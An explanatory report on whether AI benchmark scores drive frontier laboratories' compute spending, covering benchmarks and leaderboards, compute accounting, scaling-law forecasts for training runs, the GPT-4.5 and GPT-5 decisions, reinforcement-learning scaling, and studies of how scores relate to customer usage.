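# Do Evaluation Results Drive Spending on AI Compute? Benchmark Scores, Investment and Competition Between Frontier Laboratories

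## Capability scores and computing budgets

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish test scores with each release and buy computing power on a very large scale. The best-resourced of these companies, which the industry calls frontier laboratories, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A strong score and a large purchase often come within weeks of each other. Whether one led to the other depends on what the score measures and who had to agree to the purchase.

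### Tests, benchmarks and leaderboards

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, run by the model's developer or an outside body. For example, a laboratory's staff might privately give a model problems to solve partway through its training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the best-known benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it because older benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test covering 57 subjects. The new exam has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they tested every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Graduate-level reviewers and then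 the organisers checked the rest. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, according to the research group Epoch AI, and competed for a prize pool of $500,000.

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, an online guide to the scores in model launches, reproduces a benchmark question about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. The bone sits inside the sheet of tendon that attaches one of the tail muscles. The question ends, "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone? Answer with a number."

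Under the official protocol, which *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also follows, a second AI model judges whether the reply matches the correct number on file. A plain text comparison would take less computation, but it could mark a correct answer wrong because the model spelled the number out as a word. A model gets the point only if its final number is correct, however good its reasoning. The score is the percentage of questions that the model gets right, so the hummingbird question counts for 0.04 of a percentage point.

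Programming tests work differently. SWE-bench asks an AI model to find and fix the causes of real bugs in public software projects, such as a crash in the machine-learning library scikit-learn when a user passed true-or-false values to one of its statistical models. A program then runs the project's own checks on the repaired code, so scoring doesn't require a judge or a stored answer.

In both cases the score depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats it as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. The settings include how long the model may reason before it answers. The harness is the code that gives the model its task and any tools, such as web search. The guide suggests that small changes to these inputs would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. This is a guess by someone who reads benchmark code, but it is reason enough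 to be careful with a lead of one or two points.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by people's votes. On Arena, the most prominent one that uses votes, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better. A statistical model turns the votes into an Elo rating for each AI model. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), put Anthropic at 1,503 in March 2026, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. These ratings span 22 points, compared with about 97 for the top four models a year earlier. Some evaluations instead measure a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

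Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The same survey records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, and a rise from about 60% to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the programming test. A contract for computing capacity can run for five years or more, so a benchmark used to size it may stop distinguishing between models long before the contract ends.

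### What laboratories use computing power for

Compute means computing power. Laboratories use several makes of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. The conversion divides the peak number of operations a chip can perform by the H100's peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

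Laboratories use training compute to build models. They use research compute for experiments that do not themselves produce a released model, such as small trial runs, tests of new methods, and large runs that they abandon. They use inference compute to run finished models, for customers or on tests.

Outsiders have trouble separating AI companies' training costs from their research costs. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, plus research costs that the company spread over several years. Epoch AI could not establish where OpenAI drew the line between training and research, so it combined them into a single estimate of about $5 billion for research and development. The final training run, which produces the named model, accounted for a small part of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of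 R&D compute spending*, estimate 9.6% for OpenAI. For two much smaller Chinese developers that had just listed their shares, they estimate 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The sample is only three companies and the error margins are wide, but the estimated share was well below half at all three.

A test result that settled only whether OpenAI should launch a final training run would have affected about a tenth of its development budget at 2024 proportions. The rest went to work such as experiments and synthetic data, for which the public seldom sees the relevant results.

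The split of compute between development and inference differs by company and by year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving development the larger share in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes Anthropic's own use of its model Claude, which is technically inference but is counted in the development budget.

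### Who decides

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. It can therefore move capacity from an experiment to paying customers without signing a new contract. Anthropic does not disclose how it chooses between these uses. A new test result could change this allocation faster than any other decision about compute, but the allocation is also one of the hardest decisions to observe.

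A laboratory's access to compute depends partly on its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These firms decide how many data centres to build and which tenants to accept, but they depend on chipmakers for hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs rely on their parent companies, which have other uses for the same machines. Google directs about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business and uses some of the rest to recommend content to users.

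Suppliers also control some of the inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers and shares the revenue with OpenAI. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting this capacity would raise OpenAI's total by 25%.

Investors supply the money that a laboratory's sales do not, so they influence how much computing capacity it can commit to pay for. They can raise its cost of capital, though they do not allocate its chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), citing Bloomberg, linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to the company's heavy spending on compute, and contrasted OpenAI with a more disciplined Anthropic.

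### The scale of the spending

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives the best public estimate of how much of the world's AI compute the laboratories use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Those two plus Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI probably still used less than half.

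Much of the uncertainty about the five laboratories' share comes from the number of chips in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running; if it takes two, about 12 million were. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a central estimate for each laboratory, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 0.62 million at SpaceXAI, for a total of about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the running chips if installation takes one quarter, as Epoch AI prefers to assume, and 51% if it takes two. "Under half" therefore looks right on the first assumption and is a close call on the second.

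The rest of the world's AI compute goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models and work that has little to do with chatbots, such as choosing which videos and advertisements people see. The largest figures in the news are therefore a poor guide to how much spending benchmark scores could have caused. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the big cloud and internet companies will spend $770 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and much of it would go ahead even if nobody ranked chatbots. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, about $50 billion and roughly triple that of 2025, is closer to the right order of magnitude for one laboratory in one year. Commitments for later years are far larger. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*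 that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for compute, come to about $895.4 billion.

The laboratories' share of the world's AI compute may grow. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading laboratories began with 20% of the total and both trends continued, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls the exercise naive, and growth like that would run into the limits of chip production and finance. Still, the larger the laboratories' share, the more their decisions would determine the industry's total spending.

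### When a score drives a decision

An evaluation result drives a spending decision if a different result would have changed the amount, timing or use of compute.

A laboratory may sign a large computing contract soon after a high benchmark score without the score having caused it, even if commentators conclude that it did. For example, a hypothetical laboratory called Larkfield releases a model in March that scores 80% on a well-known benchmark, 15 points ahead of any rival, and in May it signs a $20 billion contract for data-centre capacity. Larkfield may have settled the size of the contract the previous autumn, before the model existed, and only finished the legal work in May. Or the model may be better at work that customers pay for, such as writing software, so that demand exceeds Larkfield's computing capacity and it rents more. In that case, the same improvement raised both the score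 and the demand. Under either explanation, Larkfield would have signed the same contract in May even if the benchmark results had never been published.

The story would be evidence that benchmark results drive spending if, for example, a lender had made its loan conditional on the result, or Larkfield's board had been considering two budgets and chose the larger one after seeing the score.

The comparison keeps the model the same and changes only its score. The score's influence therefore depends on what other evidence the laboratory has, so the same score can drive a decision in March and be irrelevant to another in September. Before release, a laboratory has little evidence of a model's quality besides its own tests, and a lower score might well have stopped a project. After six months of sales, it knows how much customers have spent, and the benchmark adds little. A single score also matters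 little when ten others agree with it. Changing that one score would not change the decision, but low results on all eleven might have.

The evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun a year of business with a different score. Purchase dates help a good deal, because they rule out some effects. Anthropic attributes part of its 2026 performance to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and a score published this month cannot have determined how many of those chips arrived this month, although it can still change how they are used. Conditions a company wrote down before a result are better evidence than explanations it offered afterwards. The most informative cases are those in which a score did not match the model's quality, because they show whether spending followed the score or the quality.

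Benchmark scores could affect computing budgets in several ways. Staff inside a laboratory test small trial models and use the results to decide whether a larger run is worth its cost. Customers who compare scores may move to the leading model, whose developer then needs more machines to serve them. Forecasts of how good the next model will be and how many people will want it help to set the size of contracts for future capacity. Investors may take a high score as a sign of future revenue, or lose confidence in a company after a rival's result. A laboratory that slips down a leaderboard may spend more to regain its place, partly by letting its model work longer on each test question. Results can also limit spending, because a developer may have promised to add safeguards or delay once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer fixed in advance.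 A published result may also persuade people who had no stake in the model, including governments and competing laboratories, that AI as a whole deserves more money.

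## Internal tests and the decision to fund a training run

A laboratory deciding whether to pay for a large training run has no benchmark scores for the model it plans to train, so it has to judge from smaller models, and it does most of that testing in private. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. At that price, a developer can't build several full-size versions and keep the best. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning is not feasible on a run that large, so the company developed methods that behave predictably across model sizes and tuned on small models instead.

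For years most training compute went to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The procedure described below developed around that stage.

### From small models to a large one

The laboratory first trains a series of small models with the recipe it intends to use for the large one. It uses them to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a study by researchers at MIT and IBM, who collected 485 models from 40 families and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. The researchers suggest starting with five models of different sizes.

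Staff then measure each model's error on held-out text, which they excluded from the training data. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.40 means about 25%.

The test text has to be new to the model, and public tests often aren't. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench were in GPT-4's training data and dropped the benchmark from its results. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from an OpenAI talk, the company's researchers prefer to test on their own internal code, which they know is not on the internet. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", the monorepo being the single repository that holds the company's code.

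With the losses in hand, staff fit a curve. A common form is

L(C) = L0 + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute and L is the loss. L0 is the error that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The number a sets how far above that floor a model with one unit of compute sits, and b sets how quickly the gap closes. Suppose that L0 = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.1 (invented numbers), and that the laboratory has trained four small models.

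| Compute (units) | Loss | Improvement on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.40 | 0.10 |

The four small runs used 1,111 units in total, about a ninth as much as the large run. They give the laboratory a forecast of 1.40 and show that each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

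The forecast is less certain than it looks in the table. A curve with no floor, drawn through the smallest and largest of the four models, misses the middle two by only about 0.02. At 10,000 units it gives a loss of 1.36 instead of 1.40, and the original curve does not reach 1.36 until about 24,000 units. The MIT and IBM researchers found that an error of about 4% is the best to expect, because even two identical runs with different random starting points give slightly different results. In the example, 4% is 0.06, more than half of the improvement that the laboratory would be paying for. They still judged forecasts with errors of up to 20% useful for making decisions, which seems right for choosing between recipes but generous for predicting the benefit of one more tenfold step.

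Most of the testing compares training recipes. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) explains the method, which is to fix a target loss and measure how much compute each recipe needs to reach it. Suppose a better way of filtering the training text lowers the loss at 1,000 units of compute from 1.50 to 1.48. The new recipe can reach the old loss of 1.50 with only about 600 units, so this small drop in loss is worth as much as having 67% more chips. The same essay calculates that a company with 4,000 processors at $25,000 each saves $5 million from a 5% improvement, and can take the saving as fewer chips, a faster run or a larger model.

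Meta describes using this comparison in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Its staff fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and counted the arithmetic operations needed to reach a set level of performance. By its account, the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model. The same announcement mentions larger models in development and investment in a new data centre called Hyperion, and does not present the efficiency gain as a reason to spend less. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta calls its plan a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last before the company goes further.

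Managers can then approve the run, change it or cancel it. Before training GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs to reduce the risk of failure. Testing continues after approval. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025) that the company often stops a big run, analyses it and restarts it. In the OpenAI talk, a researcher estimated that when the loss looked really bad during a run, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, the estimated time to completion was something like two years, but OpenAI kept going, and the estimate came down after engineers fixed a few problems. A developer can also delay a run on safety grounds, whatever the forecast of performance.

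None of these steps requires public benchmarks, which are also hard to use on small models. OpenAI fitted its curve to loss because loss is less noisy than other measures, and it found that very low pass rates on programming problems were difficult or impossible to estimate. A company can forecast benchmark scores as well as loss, and benchmarks become important again once the model is finished and the company needs results to publish.

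### What a loss forecast leaves out

In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units raises the typical probability of the right token from 22% to 25%. Nobody can tell from this increase whether the larger model will be able to repair software or check a contract.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicts performance on tasks, but that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. If models began to repair software bugs once their loss dropped below 1.45, all four small models would fail and the large one would succeed. If the threshold were 1.35, the large model would fail too, at ten times the cost of the biggest small one. The small models' results would be the same in both cases. According to the paper, companies might waste compute by pursuing new abilities at larger scales,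 because earlier trends may not hold there.

Performance on some tasks doesn't move in one direction as models get larger. On one called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A laboratory extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still.

A loss forecast is even less informative about revenue. A lower loss doesn't by itself attract customers, and a larger model costs more to run for each of them. A training recipe can scale exactly as forecast and still produce a model that few people want at the price the developer has to charge.

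### History: three results from 2020 to 2023

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula relating loss to compute had no term for a minimum loss, and its exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly every study that omits this term gets about the same exponent.

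Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was far too little data, in a paper usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. The correction was worth a lot of money to laboratories, since following the 2020 advice would have produced a worse model for the same spending. Both teams worked with held-out loss. A benchmark score alone would have been a poor way to settle the question, because it doesn't separate the effect of a good recipe from that of a large budget.

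The GPT-4 report, published in 2023, showed that OpenAI could forecast some of a model's results from much smaller models. The company fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code with high accuracy. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its pass rates on HumanEval, a public benchmark in which a model writes short Python programs. Staff excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

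Neither forecast can have persuaded OpenAI to start the run, though, because staff made the loss prediction shortly after training began and registered the HumanEval predictions at some point before it finished. At most, the forecasts could have affected the decision to continue. OpenAI may well have relied on earlier fits of the same kind when it approved the budget, but the report doesn't mention any. OpenAI does say in the report that it hopes to register predictions before future large runs begin.

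### GPT-4.5 met its forecast and disappointed

OpenAI's researchers have described a convention in which each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a tenfold step. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the models it has trained before, that GPT-4.5 matched the projection, and that returns to scale had not fallen off. He said this on launch day, when he had a strong incentive to present the model favorably, but tmychow reached a similar conclusion from outside OpenAI in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so tmychow could estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute when little else changes. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend.

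GPT-4.5 still had a poor reception. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that it clearly beat GPT-4o on general knowledge, but that many early users found it weaker at mathematics, coding and logic than smaller "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in advance that it "won't crush benchmarks". On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 137, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 142 for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier.

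Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had intended the model to be GPT-5 but changed its plans because the model never showed a big enough improvement across the board. If they are right, the test results led OpenAI to change the model's name after the company had paid for the training run.

The forecast accurately predicted the gains from ten times more pre-training, but it didn't compare them with the gains from other uses of compute. By the time the model was ready, OpenAI had found another use that produced larger gains.

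### The move to reinforcement learning

That other use was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It is part of post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, estimates that pre-training once took 90% to 99% of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with further training that used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely raised the score. OpenAI has not confirmed either point.

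Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

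This explains why a smaller run was possible, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it had too little time. Reinforcement learning at that size would have needed more experiments and more good training problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI inferred this whole account from outside OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but doubts that this mattered much.

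Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training.

### Forecasting the return on reinforcement learning

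A laboratory that wants to put hundreds of millions of dollars into reinforcement learning needs forecasts for it as well, and these are much less mature. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did their work at Meta and several universities. They described the existing practice as "more art than science". Instead of loss they measured the share of held-out problems that a model solves, and they fitted an S-shaped curve:

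R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. With invented values of 20% for R0, 60% for A, 1 for B and 10,000 GPU-hours for Cmid (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour), the pass rate reaches 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million. The last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three points. Whether to fund it depends mostly on A, which is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

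The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times as much as its largest single run. Some small details changed the ceiling substantially. For example, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, so a small trial can lead a laboratory to choose the wrong recipe unless the laboratory estimates the ceiling as well as the current score. For their best recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the result at 100,000. That is a twofold extrapolation, compared with 10,000-fold for OpenAI's GPT-4 prediction.

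*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on subjects other than the one the model had practised. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted the S-shaped curve and a simpler one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to almost twice the compute. The forecasts held up well in mathematics and on the average of all tests, but much less well in coding and planning. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. A developer who had budgeted on the rising curve would have been too optimistic about the second model.

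Longer forecasts have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used programs that learn to play two video games, and predicted results for training runs up to 100 times larger. The programs' relative (Elo) ratings were much easier to predict than the rewards they earned. Meta says that Muse Spark's accuracy on problems outside its training set rose smoothly and predictably, but its published evidence is two charts in a product announcement.

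Outsiders disagree even about how much reinforcement learning a well-documented model received. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, while Epoch AI estimates about a fifth.

This shift also makes internal tests more like public ones. A pass rate on mathematics problems is the same kind of number that laboratories publish, whereas a private loss on company code has no equivalent on a leaderboard. Khatri and colleagues checked their results on AIME, a school mathematics competition that is also a standard public benchmark.

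### Do internal results outweigh public scores?

Internal results are much better placed than public scores to influence funding, because a laboratory commits money to a run before the model has any public score. Statements from staff and companies fit this. Chen described projections from earlier models, OpenAI's researchers described trial runs and loss on private code, and Meta described its scaling-law comparison. *Compute Multipliers* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the efficiency gains found by such testing among the company's most valuable secrets. Those gains would hardly be worth guarding if leaderboards decided which recipe to scale up.

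Internal tests seem to have less influence on the size of the run. OpenAI's researchers said that they were aiming for "another 10x jump" with GPT-4.5, and that no single cluster of machines was big enough for it. OpenAI seems to have set the target by convention, then fitted it to the available hardware and used testing to make it achievable. The total budget looks even less sensitive to any one result, since much of the capacity comes from contracts signed well before the run. Disappointing results in 2025 did not shrink OpenAI's development budget, though they may have changed how the company spent it.

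GPT-5 is the strongest example suggesting that outside scores influence decisions about training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". If so, a comparison with a rival helped to redirect a very large amount of compute, despite a good internal forecast. But OpenAI probably made that comparison privately, by running both models on its own problems. You's remark is evidence that relative performance mattered, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have acted differently if nobody had published a score.

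Internal tests therefore seem to influence how a laboratory designs a run, and whether it continues the run, more than public scores do. They have less influence on how much compute the laboratory buys. The evidence is thin. None of these accounts includes a budget paper, a forecast dated before the money was approved, or a run that managers cancelled because the small models scaled badly. Most come from companies at a launch, and the two former OpenAI employees are anonymous. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revealed even less about their procedures. The published forecasts are also likely to be the ones that came true, since a laboratory that dropped a run after a bad fit would have little reason to announce it.

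## Scores and customer demand

A high benchmark score could raise a laboratory's spending on inference compute by attracting customers. This requires buyers to respond to the published score itself, not only to the model's quality. A company that tries two models on its own contracts and keeps the better one is responding to quality.

The score, price, product and publicity usually all change when a new model is released. The price is normally a charge per million tokens. The product is the software around the model, such as a coding agent that lets the model read and edit a project's files and run tests.

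xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, released in August 2025, shows how hard it is to separate them. xAI promoted it as a fast, cheap model for programmers, arranged partnerships with coding apps and subsidised the price. One popular app, Roo Code, offered it free. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that within a week it had a huge share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Its scores may have contributed, but the sales figures give no way to work out how much.

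### Isolating the effect of a score

Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would give only some users, chosen at random, access to a new model, which would measure the effect of the model. To isolate the effect of its score, a researcher would have to change only what buyers know about the score.

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical laboratory, sells a model with a published score of 80%. A researcher recruits 2,000 business customers and shows half of them a comparison page that includes the score and the other half the same page without it. If the first group spends $1.1 million on Larkfield's model over six months and the second spends $1 million, showing the score raised spending by about 10%, subject to sampling error.

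A correction to a published score would be a natural version of this experiment. If a benchmark's maintainers found a scoring error and cut Larkfield's result from 80% to 72%, a researcher could compare the change in the model's usage with the change for similar models. But the correction might also attract bad press, which could affect usage separately from the score.

The existing studies of usage do neither. They compare models that differ in several ways at once, which creates three difficulties.

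Prices rarely change while a model is on sale, which makes the effect of price on demand hard to measure. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, followed 53 models for 27 weeks. Only about 0.02% of the variation in price came from models changing price over time, so Lisk could not separate the effect of a model's price from the effects of its other features. He had to combine the models into 20 broader products to estimate how buyers respond to price. He also included each model's Arena rating as a measure of quality, but he used a single rating from the end of the period, so the study can't show what happens to sales when a rating changes.

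Demirer and colleagues got around the price problem for open models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. Comparing those companies on the same day held the model's quality fixed, and the researchers found that a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens. The same method doesn't work for scores, because a model's benchmark score is the same whoever sells it.

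Another difficulty is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor the benchmarks shared. If usage rises with a programming score, buyers may care about programming or another ability that improved with it, or they may prefer newer models.

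Model releases can also coincide with changes inside the companies that buy AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. Its monthly spending on AI tools rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a period that included three major model releases. Spending grew faster around the releases but didn't jump on any one date, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the new models from that of the push to double output.

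### Usage on OpenRouter and Azure

Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft and Amazon, combined OpenRouter data for 2025 with records of individual firms' usage up to June 2025 from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They took scores from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from eight benchmarks.

Each extra point on the index went with a price about 4% higher, but the index alone explained only 10% of the differences in price among 152 models. Open models cost about 87% less than proprietary ones with the same score.

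Most usage didn't go to the highest-scoring models. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, but half of all tokens went to models scoring about 0.44 or less, and 90% went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used varied widely by type of work, from 0.32 for translation to 0.51 for programming. A laboratory that raises its score from 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore improving on a level of performance that many buyers already chose not to pay for. Programmers are the most likely to respond to the improvement, and they accounted for nearly half of recent tokens on OpenRouter, which is probably far more than their share of AI use elsewhere.

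Demirer and colleagues also examined usage in the 20 days before and after several releases.

| Release | Main change | Usage after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | Clearly better than GPT-4 | On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell at once |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, February 2025) | Fast and cheap, but not among the strongest | Total use on OpenRouter grew along with it |
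| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Among the best at coding | Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rivals barely changed |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Cheap or free in coding apps | It gained a huge share within a week, while other leading models kept to their earlier trends |

The two releases with the clearest gains in quality mainly led a developer's existing customers to switch to its newer model. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. The releases that seemed to enlarge the market were cheap models, and Grok Code Fast 1 was the only one followed by an unusual jump in total tokens.

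This is evidence against scores driving demand, but a 20-day window would miss a slower response. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models when Google released it, gained share gradually while demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

The launch of Claude 4 Sonnet helps to partly separate the effect of quality from that of price, because Anthropic charged nearly the same for it as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many customers switched immediately, which price cannot explain. Many others stayed with the older model even though the new one scored higher and cost about the same. They may have built software around the older model's behavior, or found it better at tasks the benchmarks did not cover.

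### Many buyers chose models with lower scores

The most direct attempt to relate scores to usage comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They took the number of tokens that each model handled on OpenRouter in July 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = a + b · log(price) + c · open + d · scores

Here "open" marks whether people can download the model, and "scores" stands for its results on several benchmarks, each with its own coefficient. In the version with four benchmarks and 127 models, a score one standard deviation higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was associated with about three times as many tokens, while the same increase on AIME, the mathematics competition, was associated with about 70% fewer. The coefficients for GPQA and for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, were positive but too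 uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Overlap between the benchmarks is a more likely explanation for this result than customers avoiding models because they are good at mathematics. Each coefficient describes models that differ on one test but match on the other three, and there are few such models. Nagle and Yue warn that their regressions do not identify causes. The equation can't settle how much scores matter, but it gives reason to distrust any single figure for the sales that an extra benchmark point brings.

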